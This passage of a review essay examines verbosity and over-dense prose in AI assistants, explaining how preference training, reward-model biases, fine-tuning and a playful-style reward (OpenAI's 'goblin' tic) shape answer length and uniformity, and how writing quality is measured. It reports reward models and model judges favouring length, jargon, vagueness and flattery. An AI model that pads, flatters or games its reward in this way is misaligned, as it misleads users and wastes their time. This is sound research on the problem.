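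YapBench also calculates the cost of the extra tokens from the model's price. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $20 per million output tokens. At that rate, 100 unneeded tokens in each of 1,000 answers cost $2. If 1,000 people each read one of those answers at 250 words a minute, the roughly 75 extra words per answer would take them about five hours in total. For short answers like these, nearly all of the waste is readers' time.

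### The bicycle ride, sentence by sentence

Most questions have no one-word answer. When OpenAI's San Francisco cyclist asked about riding to the beach, GPT-5.5 Instant, the older model, answered in about 180 words, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered in 70. Here is one way to sort the older answer:

| Content of the older answer | Words | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably yes"; no meaningful rain; a headwind with gusts of 20–25 mph; bring a light windbreaker | 39 | Needed |
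| A drop in temperature; coastal mist; a cotton shirt that might feel clammy; a warning about surf and rip currents | 104 | Depends on the rider |
| A second assurance about staying dry; "Here's what I'd plan for"; a remark that the wind won't make the rider wet | 34 | Padding |

The necessary information would fit in 21 words: "Probably yes: no rain in the forecast. Expect a headwind gusting to 25 mph near the beach, and bring a windbreaker."

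Less than a fifth of the answer is obvious padding. Well over half is true, relevant to a trip to the beach and possibly useful to someone, so it is much harder to train away. For example, the cyclist asked about rain, and OpenAI praises the newer model for keeping only "the details the rider needs", but if the cyclist planned to swim afterwards, the surf warning was the most important sentence in the older answer.

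Whether to mention the mist is also debatable, since it affects whether the rider stays dry. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out and changed "Probably yes" to "Yes". An answer can get shorter by losing uncertainty as well as padding, and readers who see only the short version can't tell which was cut.

The newer answer has some padding too, since 20 of its 70 words offer to watch the forecast. It also came with a weather widget, so some of the forecast moved from the prose into a graphic that isn't included in the word count.

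When the cyclist added that they would leave around 5:30, the older model wrote about 165 more words, mostly repeating the forecast. Sentences that were useful in the first answer were padding in the second because the cyclist had just read them. The newer model used 50 words and repeated only the advice about rain and the windbreaker.

### When prose is too dense

In 2026 users began to complain of the opposite fault: some of the strongest models were hard to understand.

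*Pairing with AI #2*, a software developer's blog post from August 2026, describes Claude Opus 5's output as often incomprehensible. The developer had asked the model to review code for a tool that suggests alternative text. Opus 5 called the suggestions "the product" and an acknowledgment "garnish", and added that garnish "shouldn't be able to take the meal down". The developer could not tell what the meal was or which part had the problem.

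The original probably means "If the permissions are wrong, the user still gets the suggestions and loses only the emoji and the summary," which is about half as long. The original was difficult because the reader had to match each part of a metaphor to a part of the program, so cutting words would not have helped much.

The post also quotes another developer, Matt Pocock, who complained about Opus: "I built this app and I have no idea what it's saying." A model that has just read a large program may make up names for what it finds there, and even the program's author has never seen those names.

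The developer then gave Opus 5 a set of writing rules based on a controlled form of English for aircraft manuals, and found the output easy to understand again. The faults that disappeared included odd analogies, invented jargon, long sentences and several synonyms for one thing. Synonyms can do harm in technical writing because a reader who meets "acknowledgment", "receipt" and "confirmation" may reasonably look for three different things.

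A Hacker News user made a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 22 September 2026. According to Wu and colleagues, the user guessed that the model was writing densely to save tokens, but gave no evidence. A Chinese reviewer found Astra's fiction precise when the model used a writing skill, but without one it repeated explanations in a popular-science piece of about 2,000 characters. In September, users of DeepSeek's much smaller V4.1 Flash also complained of invented expressions and convoluted sentences, though the user who started that discussion praised the technical work the model had completed.

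These reports are anecdotal, so they can show that over-dense prose occurs but not how often. People who find a model clear have little reason to post about it, and few of the posts include the full prompt and answer. The *Pairing with AI #2* developer did not have the problem with Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet models, which suggests that using a model for programming does not inevitably produce over-dense prose.

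### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Both companies released new models on 22 September 2026, the day of the Hacker News complaint, and both promised better communication. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 release page, Anthropic presented the improvement as a response to users' feedback about opaque phrasing and jargon.

Early testers agreed. Oberoi quotes an engineer at the finance company Ramp, who had found "verbose, hard-to-follow output" the biggest frustration with leading models and thought the new model had fixed this. An engineer at the Chicago Trading Company found its writing more coherent than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose these testimonials for its launch, so they are weak evidence. Some users with no stated link to the company also preferred the new model's prose, but the posts Wu and colleagues found do not include complete prompts and answers.

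OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* lists "Collaboration style" as an area of improvement alongside coding and factuality. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), the company brought Astra's "improved communication style" to the two cheaper models and expected more clarity and fewer details of little value. OpenAI did this on the same day that a user objected to Astra's style, and it did not present the change as a response to complaints about Astra.

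Both could be right, because removing minor details shortens an answer but can leave sentences that are still hard to read. The release page also shows examples of better phrasing, but Wu and colleagues describe these as selected demonstrations that do not establish how the models write across all tasks. They suggest measuring reading effort separately from task completion.

### Short and easy to read

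The best available numbers on the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 come from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. 杨 (2026), in *AI 写作特征减少*, a Chinese news report, gives the results for answers from August and September:

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (words) | 453 | 481 |
| Average sentence (words) | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
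| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |

The model that testers praised as easier to follow wrote longer answers, averaging about 48 sentences compared with 37, so it had become worse if measured by word count alone.

The shorter sentences may not explain the praise either. Per 1,000 words, Opus 5.5 used about 19 fewer dashes and semicolons than Opus 5 and wrote about 17 more sentences. If full stops replaced most of those dashes and semicolons, that alone would account for the drop in sentence length, with no change in wording. 杨's figures do not show whether this happened, but they are a reason not to assume that shorter sentences are simpler.

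A model can cost less to run without giving shorter answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Part of the saving comes from a lower price per token and part from using tokens more efficiently, but those tokens include text that the user may never see.

A correction in *Pairing with AI #2* makes a 15-word sentence by Opus 5 easier to read without changing the word count. The original begins "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds" and ends with the remark that "the spec keeps it honest". The reader has to remember "behavior" for six words before reaching its verb. The corrected version begins "The behavior still holds", keeps the remark about the spec and moves the rest into a second sentence, "I only deleted the comment."

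An outsider would still have trouble with the phrase about a spec keeping something honest. A better version for them might be "The program still behaves the same way, and a test checks this. I only deleted the comment." A programmer on the project might find those 17 words a little slow. Over-dense prose and over-explanation both come from misjudging what the reader knows, and a writer who corrects for one can easily make the other mistake.

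Word count is therefore a fair way to compare the concision of two answers only when both give readers what they need and are clear on first reading.

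## How training makes prose longer and more uniform

A base model has no usual answer length, because it continues whatever text it receives. Assistants develop one during later training, and researchers know most about the effect of preference training.

### How a slight preference for length adds up

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater will choose answer A over answer B:

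`P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)`

Here σ is the logistic function, `σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))`, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers give the reward model many pairs of answers and adjust it until its scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters unknowingly add 0.3 to an answer's score for every extra 100 words. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one scores 0.6 higher and wins about 65% of the time. Even if the shorter answer deserves 0.4 more for its content, the longer one still scores 0.2 higher and wins about 55% of the time.

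A rater who picked the longer answer in 65 of 100 close comparisons might never notice a pattern. But the reward model learns from all the choices together, and the developers then adjust the assistant to get higher scores from it. Adding 100 words raises the score by 0.3 on almost any topic, while giving a better explanation requires the assistant to know more about the subject.

### Length in early preference training

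In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three public preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, votes on a technical forum decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a program produced a better and a worse reply by giving a model different instructions.

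| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by comparing answers only with others of similar length. If training had improved the content, a 120-token answer from after training should have scored clearly higher than one from before it. For WebGPT, the scores were hardly any higher, and almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Length explained less of the gain for Stack, partly because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

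The WebGPT results also show how a reward model can exaggerate a weak preference. People chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. The model learned little from most comparisons and gave both answers nearly the same score. When its scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one.

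Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length, with full marks for hitting a target such as 156 tokens. On WebGPT, judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. With the length-only formula, the figure was 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, compared with 63% and 58% after normal training.

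The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. The researchers also had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the answers from length-only training, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that a penalty in length-only training for straying far from the starting model discouraged mere repetition, so the model lengthened its answers with description instead.

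After the researchers balanced the Stack preference data by length, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and judges preferred them to answers from the usual training. Balancing failed on the WebGPT data, where it left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing.

All of this concerns small models from 2023, and developers have since learnt to watch for the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes verbosity and formatting habits as easier to detect and reduce in training than subtler biases such as flattery. A program can count words and bullet points, but somebody has to judge whether praise is deserved.

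### Five cues that can raise a score

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how four open reward models respond to five superficial cues, including length. For each cue, a language model rewrote an answer to increase the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, they differed mainly in the cue. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models' scores.

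The examples below come from answers about the benefits of exercise.

| Cue | Example | Reward models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Extra detail about jogging, cycling and cortisol | Disagreed often |
| Structure | Three benefits as a numbered list | Liked it about as much |
| Jargon | "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure | Liked it much more |
| Flattery | Praise for an "insightful question" | Liked it about as much, or slightly less |
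| Vagueness | "supports health", with no explanation of how | Liked it much more |

Across all five cues, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in over 50% of cases, which is worse than chance. For structure, the models chose the list in nearly 90% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed only about 13% of the time. A model that learns to write in bullet points may therefore be giving raters what they prefer.

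The reward models had learnt from data in which some of the cues were slightly more common among winning answers. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a cue and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The reward model had amplified a weak pattern in its training data, as had happened with length on WebGPT.

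When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer with the cue was rejected, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This is good evidence that the training data caused part of the problem.

The jargon result may help explain the over-dense prose that users complained about in 2026. If a reward model scores technical terms higher, training will push an assistant towards them, even though readers prefer plain words. This is only an inference, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their reward models, and the four in the study are much smaller. But the result suggests that padding and over-dense prose could come from the same stage of training.

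Language models would also respond to the cues if they replaced human raters. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used three commercial models as judges, the models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Why familiar answers crowd out the others

A bias towards length makes answers longer but not necessarily more alike. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a separate cause for uniformity, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do this too, they will slightly favour the more conventional of two equally good answers.

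The effect on a trained model follows from what preference training tries to achieve. Developers want high scores, but they also want to keep the model close to its starting point, because a model that pursues the score alone may drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. For a single request, let `π_ref(y)` be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and `π(y)` the trained model's. Training looks for the π that maximises

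`Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]`

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

To find the best π, define a new distribution:

`π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z`

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) gives `r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z`. With that in place of r(y), the quantity to maximise becomes

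`β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]`

The first term is the same for every π. The sum in the second is another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π and `π*` are identical. The best choice is therefore `π*`, or, leaving out the constant:

`π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)`

Typicality bias enters through the reward. Zhang and colleagues use the starting model's own probability as a measure of how familiar an answer is, and split the reward into true quality and a bonus for familiarity:

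`r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)`

A positive α means that raters favour familiar text. Because `exp[(α/β) log π_ref(y)]` is the same as `π_ref(y)` to the power α/β, the best distribution becomes

`π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β)`, with `γ = 1 + α/β`

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so the trained model's probabilities for them are the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already more common.

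Suppose a model can open a story in three equally good ways, which it uses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3, so each share is cubed and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The new shares are about 78%, 17% and 5%. The most common opening was 2.5 times as likely as the least common and is now more than 15 times as likely, even though no rater thought the least common one was bad. If α were zero, the shares would not have changed.

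Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for both correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had the same correctness rating. On average, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

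Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer, in which case the raters were rightly rewarding clarity. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they use the average probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates support the direction of the effect but not its size.

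That difference affects length, because every extra word makes a whole answer less probable. If raters preferred more probable answers in the formula's sense, training would make answers shorter. Preference training has often made them longer, so some other part of the reward must outweigh this effect.

The paper's demonstrations show the predicted outcome. In one, a model answered five separate requests for a joke about cars with the same joke about a fork in the road. Another request was for stories that start with "He was still in the building." All three printed results were detective stories in which the words echoed in the detective's mind, and two of the detectives had the surname Miller.

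Collecting more ratings would not help, because even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include their liking for conventional answers, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

### Where the variety disappears

Fortier and colleagues found that much of the sameness was already in place before preference training, which suggests that raters' tastes may not be its main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) helps to explain why it appears so early. The researchers compared three versions of the open model OLMo 3 that started from the same base model. Each version gave 16 answers to the same prompts across 15 tasks, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

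| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the variety the Think version lost disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Preference training removed only a little more. The Instruct version was trained on a wider range of sources and kept more variety during fine-tuning, but lost much of it in preference training. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, lost very little.

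The comparison between Think and Instruct is confounded, because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then recovered some variety. Still, raters' preference for the familiar doesn't easily explain Think's loss of variety, since most of it happened before any rater or reward model was involved. Imitating a small number of teachers seems to be enough to cause such a loss.

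Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's output can be less varied or more varied than the texts it should match, depending on the model and the data. It also reports that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

Wording can become more varied as meaning becomes less so, which means readers may not notice the loss in any single answer. On a creative-writing task, the Think version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model included about seven distinct ones, while 16 from the trained models included fewer than three. But a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. It preferred stories from RL-Zero, which kept its variety,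 in only about half of their comparisons.

Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with correct answers only. On tasks with precise formatting instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained, so most of it was not due to fewer mistakes. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained.

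### OpenAI's goblins

Outsiders can study each training stage of open models like OLMo 3, but companies rarely say what they reward in their own products. One exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces one verbal tic, mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, from users' complaints back to a specific reward.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so "goblin" may still have been very rare after the increase.

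The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

The system prompt for Nerdy asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explains some of the whimsy. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the two words. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned creatures.

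The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A model uses the same parameters for every personality, so adjusting them for one can affect the others.

OpenAI describes how later training can strengthen such a habit:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
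2. Some of the answers that score well contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns the word again from the examples, now as part of a normal answer.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

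After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also had to add an instruction to suppress those words for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

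This evidence is unusually direct because OpenAI could inspect the reward, the training runs and the data. OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would be the most decisive test. The spread beyond Nerdy and the reuse of answers happened together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

"Goblin" was also an easy tic to trace, because a program can search for the word and few answers need it. If a reward slightly favoured closing summaries or groups of three, those habits could spread in the same way and be much harder to trace.

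### The search for the source of "delve"

No company has published a similar account of "delve", so Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had to investigate it from outside. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

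Juzek and Ward tested whether ChatGPT had simply copied its training data. OpenAI has not released that data, so they checked likely ingredients, including scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia. The 21 words were far rarer there than in abstracts by ChatGPT. A collection of texts in different varieties of English did not support another popular theory, that "delve" is common in the English of countries where companies hire raters, such as Nigeria, but the collection's samples are small.

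They then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base version without post-training and a chat version with it. Abstracts by people and by ChatGPT were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. This points to post-training as the cause, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning or preference training is responsible. It also doesn't separate the effect of the 21 words from that of everything else typical of ChatGPT's prose.

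Finally, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the words. Overall they slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. They showed no clear preference for the other abstracts. Juzek and Ward called the experiment inconclusive and suggested that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words had made some abstracts worse.

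Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), had a clearer result. They first had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The version with post-training used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, while the base version used it less than once. They then had the model write hundreds of versions of the same abstract, and paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words that post-training had made more common and one with few. They left out versions with the most notorious words, such as "delve". The 400 participants came mostly from African countries, because technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South.

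In the 4,039 choices left after exclusions for inattention and haste, participants picked the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. The difference is small but too large to put down to chance. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score gap of just under 0.1. If a reward model learnt exactly that gap and β were 0.1, the formula for `π*` would multiply the odds of the favoured abstract by about 2.6. A small preference among participants could therefore have an obvious effect on a model's prose.

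The experiment shows that raters can favour such words, but not that Llama acquired them this way. Juzek and Ward assume that supervised fine-tuning contributes little to word overuse. The OLMo 3 results seem to weaken that assumption because they show large effects at that stage, although on meaning rather than individual words.

The raters' reasons are unknown too. They may use these words themselves, or they may be skimming an unfamiliar text and taking "nuanced" as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward also note that raters and the people who complain about "delve" often live in different parts of the world. A model that matches its raters' taste could therefore still annoy its users.

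### Explanations that don't depend on raters

Boggia suggests that models picked up the corrective contrast partly from advertising copy and motivational posts, where lines like "This is not a course. It is a journey" are common. He calls this influence plausible, but nobody has counted how often the pattern occurs in a model's training data. When he asked Claude models for promotional copy, they used the pattern 26 times per 10,000 words, but he had no comparable human texts. Learning the pattern from the web would not explain why models use it more than people do in speeches and less than people do in informal answers.

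**The kind of text people request.** Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that the typical AI style arises while a model is writing, and that preference training does not make it worse. Training data contain many kinds of text, but users mostly ask for explanations. A model therefore draws on the formal, expository part of what it has learnt, where headings and phrases such as "in conclusion" are common. Some of these features also reinforce themselves, since a model that has just written one bullet point is most likely to write another.

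Mahapatra compared essays by 13 models with a large collection of many kinds of human text. On average, headings appeared about 169 times as often in the models' essays as in the human text, and "in conclusion" about 50 times as often. These ratios are hard to interpret because human essays on the same topics, such as remote work and climate change, would also contain more conclusions than the average web page.

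The claim about preference training rests on four pairs of models, each with one post-trained model and one without post-training. Overuse rose in three pairs, nearly thirteenfold in one of them, and fell by 14% in the fourth. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few features and such extreme values, the test could easily miss a real effect. Boggia instead cites Reinhart and colleagues' finding that post-trained models are further from human style than base models are.

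Mahapatra's more useful figures are for base models, all of which already differed from the collection of human texts. A base version of Llama 3.1 used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human texts did. Preference training can't have directly caused these differences. But the model dates from 2024, so it may have learnt the phrase from web pages written with ChatGPT's help. Mahapatra acknowledges that no experiment has confirmed the proposed mechanism.

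Sampling settings that favour likely words can make prose more predictable, and Boggia considers this a contributing factor. These settings can't explain the loss of variety in OLMo 3, because Karouzos and colleagues used the same ones for every version, including the base model. Shaib and colleagues found that changing the temperature hardly affected how often a model repeated sentence templates.

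Most assistants write in a single pass, so they can't go back and delete a clumsy contrast. Boggia treats this as a secondary influence that leaves a habit unedited but doesn't create it. The OLMo 3 base model also wrote in one pass, and its answers were far more varied. Letting a model reason first didn't help either. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think version's private reasoning, its answers became less accurate but, on nearly every task, no more varied. Single-pass writing better explains problems of order and repetition, such as a main point that arrives late, though none of these experiments measured those problems.

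A model that can't tell whether a question comes from a pupil or a specialist may explain too much to be safe. This could account for the older model's answer to the San Francisco cyclist, since the model didn't know whether the cyclist planned to swim. But it doesn't account for the extra text that Borisov and colleagues measured, because almost any reader who asks who wrote *1984* wants only a name.

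Raters may add to the problem because they judge answers to other people's questions and don't have to act on them. An extra paragraph of background hardly inconveniences them and may even help them follow the topic. This would link the length bias in preference data to over-explanation, but the studies above did not test it.

### Which causes have been shown

Several of these causes could contribute to the same habit. A model might learn a pattern from web text, raters might slightly favour it, and fine-tuning on the model's own answers might then make it more common. The table separates what experiments have established from what researchers infer, and lists a test that would help settle each case.

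| Possible cause | State of the evidence | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Length bias in preference data | Shown in small open models, where balancing one dataset shortened the answers | The same experiment on a current commercial model |
| A reward that favours a particular tic | Well supported in one case, OpenAI's goblins | Training the same model without the reward |
| Fine-tuning on few sources | Well supported by the timing of the loss in OLMo 3 | Fine-tuning one base model on two datasets that differ only in the number of sources |
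| Raters' taste for familiar text | Bias found in ratings; its effect on finished models inferred from a formula | Training on ratings with the bias removed |
| Raters' taste for words like "nuanced" | Small preference shown; its role in real training inferred | Comparing a model just before and just after preference training |
| The kind of text people request | Inferred | Comparing base models with human essays on the same topics |
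| Promotional web text | Inferred | Counting the patterns in the training data |
| Decoding | Ruled out as the reason OLMo 3 lost variety in post-training; may still add to predictability | Varying the settings and having readers judge the results |
| Writing in a single pass | Inferred | Comparing first drafts with revisions by the same model |
| Not knowing the reader | Inferred | Asking the same questions with and without a description of the reader |

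## How the quality of writing is evaluated

Testing any of these causes, or any remedy, requires a way to decide whether one text is better than another. Researchers mainly use four.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern count | Texts and a list of words or constructions | A rate or a weighted score | Treats useful and empty uses of a pattern alike |
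| Expert annotation | Texts, a guide and experienced editors | Marked passages, labels and a verdict | Slow, and editors disagree about the verdict |
| Blind preference | Two unlabelled answers to one request | A choice, or a win rate over many choices | Gives no reason, and can reward length or flattery |
| Model judge | Texts and scoring instructions | Thousands of scores or choices | Favours long answers and often its own, and overlooks faults that editors mark |

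### Counting patterns

A pattern count takes little computation, is repeatable, and points to exact words. *Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026) describes the aim as "a linter rather than a critic". A linter is a tool programmers use to flag suspicious lines of code. It finds only what is on its list, so one that searched for "delve" and em dashes would not flag the library notice, in which every sentence has twelve words.

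Some tools combine several counts into one score. EQ-Bench, a family of public tests for language models, publishes a Slop Score for creative writing and essays. According to Wu and colleagues, it gives explicit weights to overused words, contrast constructions and trigrams, which are sequences of three words. Anyone can therefore check why a text scored badly, but the total can hide differences that readers would notice. With invented weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, a text that scores 40 on each count gets 40 overall. A text that scores 10 on words, 90 on contrasts and 40 on trigrams also gets 40, although it uses far more contrasts.

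Averaging across genres causes a similar problem. The models that Boggia tested overused the corrective contrast in speeches and underused it in informal answers, but the plain average of the seven index values is about 1.2, close to the human value of 1. Boggia therefore proposes a calibration error, calculated by taking the logarithm of each genre's index, ignoring the sign and averaging the results. An error of zero means that the model matches people in every genre. The error for the seven genres is about 0.65, so the models typically overused or underused the contrast by a factor of nearly two.

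### When the program miscounts

All of these scores depend on the program finding the right sentences. To check this, Boggia and a second annotator read 206 passages of Italian, each about 150 words long, and marked the genuine corrective contrasts. The program searched for the frame "non … ma" ("not … but"). Boggia's published figures imply these counts:

| | Passages by models (26) | Passages by people (180) |
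|---|---|---|
| Contrasts the program flagged | 22 | 29 |
| Genuine ones among them | 18 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.17 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are genuine. Models tend to use the corrective contrast in its textbook form. People mostly use "not" and "but" for an ordinary contrast, as in "The shop was not open, but we waited", where the second clause doesn't correct the first.

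The difference in precision can make a comparison useless. Suppose the program counts 30 contrasts per 10,000 words for both a model and a group of people. At these precisions, about 25 of the model's contrasts and 5 of the people's are genuine. The index would be 1, but the true ratio would be nearly 5 if the program misses the same share of contrasts in both.

The program missed 21 of the 44 genuine contrasts that the annotators found. In transcribed speech it found one out of seven, mainly because speakers corrected themselves with words such as "cioè" ("that is"), which it did not search for. The figure of 0.82 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 26 passages.

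A better program would not solve everything, because the two annotators gave the same label only 66% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Here it was 0.35, which Boggia calls only fair.

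### Counting the uses that nobody needed

Even a genuine contrast may be exactly what a passage needs. Wu and colleagues, whose review reports no new measurements, propose separate figures for how often a pattern occurs and how often it is out of place. Take N responses from one model, in one language and for one kind of task:

`I = (1/N) Σ 1{pattern occurs in response i}`

`U = (1/N) Σ 1{pattern occurs in response i} · A_i`

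`1{…}` equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. `A_i` equals 1 if an annotator judges at least one use of the pattern in response i unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise. I is the pattern's incidence, and U is its unwarranted incidence.

Suppose two models each answer 200 requests, and a researcher looks for closing summaries (invented figures):

| | Answers with a summary | Needless summaries | I | U |
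|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40% | 30% |
| Model B | 120 | 20 | 60% | 10% |

Simply counting summaries makes Model B look worse, but Model A gives readers three times as many reasons to complain. Model B may have written more long reports, where a summary helps.

Both figures count responses, so an answer with seven empty contrasts adds no more to them than an answer with one. Incidence also rises with length, so Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both. They also advise researchers to look for candidate patterns in one sample and test them in another, because a phrase that is common in the first sample by chance can be mistaken for a habit.

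### Three editors look for "slop"

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI text. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 specialists, most of whom worked in language technology, machine learning or writing, to define it. The researchers sorted the answers into codes, tried them out with five copy-editors, and settled on seven under three themes.

| Theme | Code | What editors look for | Agreement (AC1) |
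|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words with little content | 0.55 |
| | Relevance | Content that does not serve the request or purpose | 0.24 |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading statements | 0.75 |
| | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.73 |
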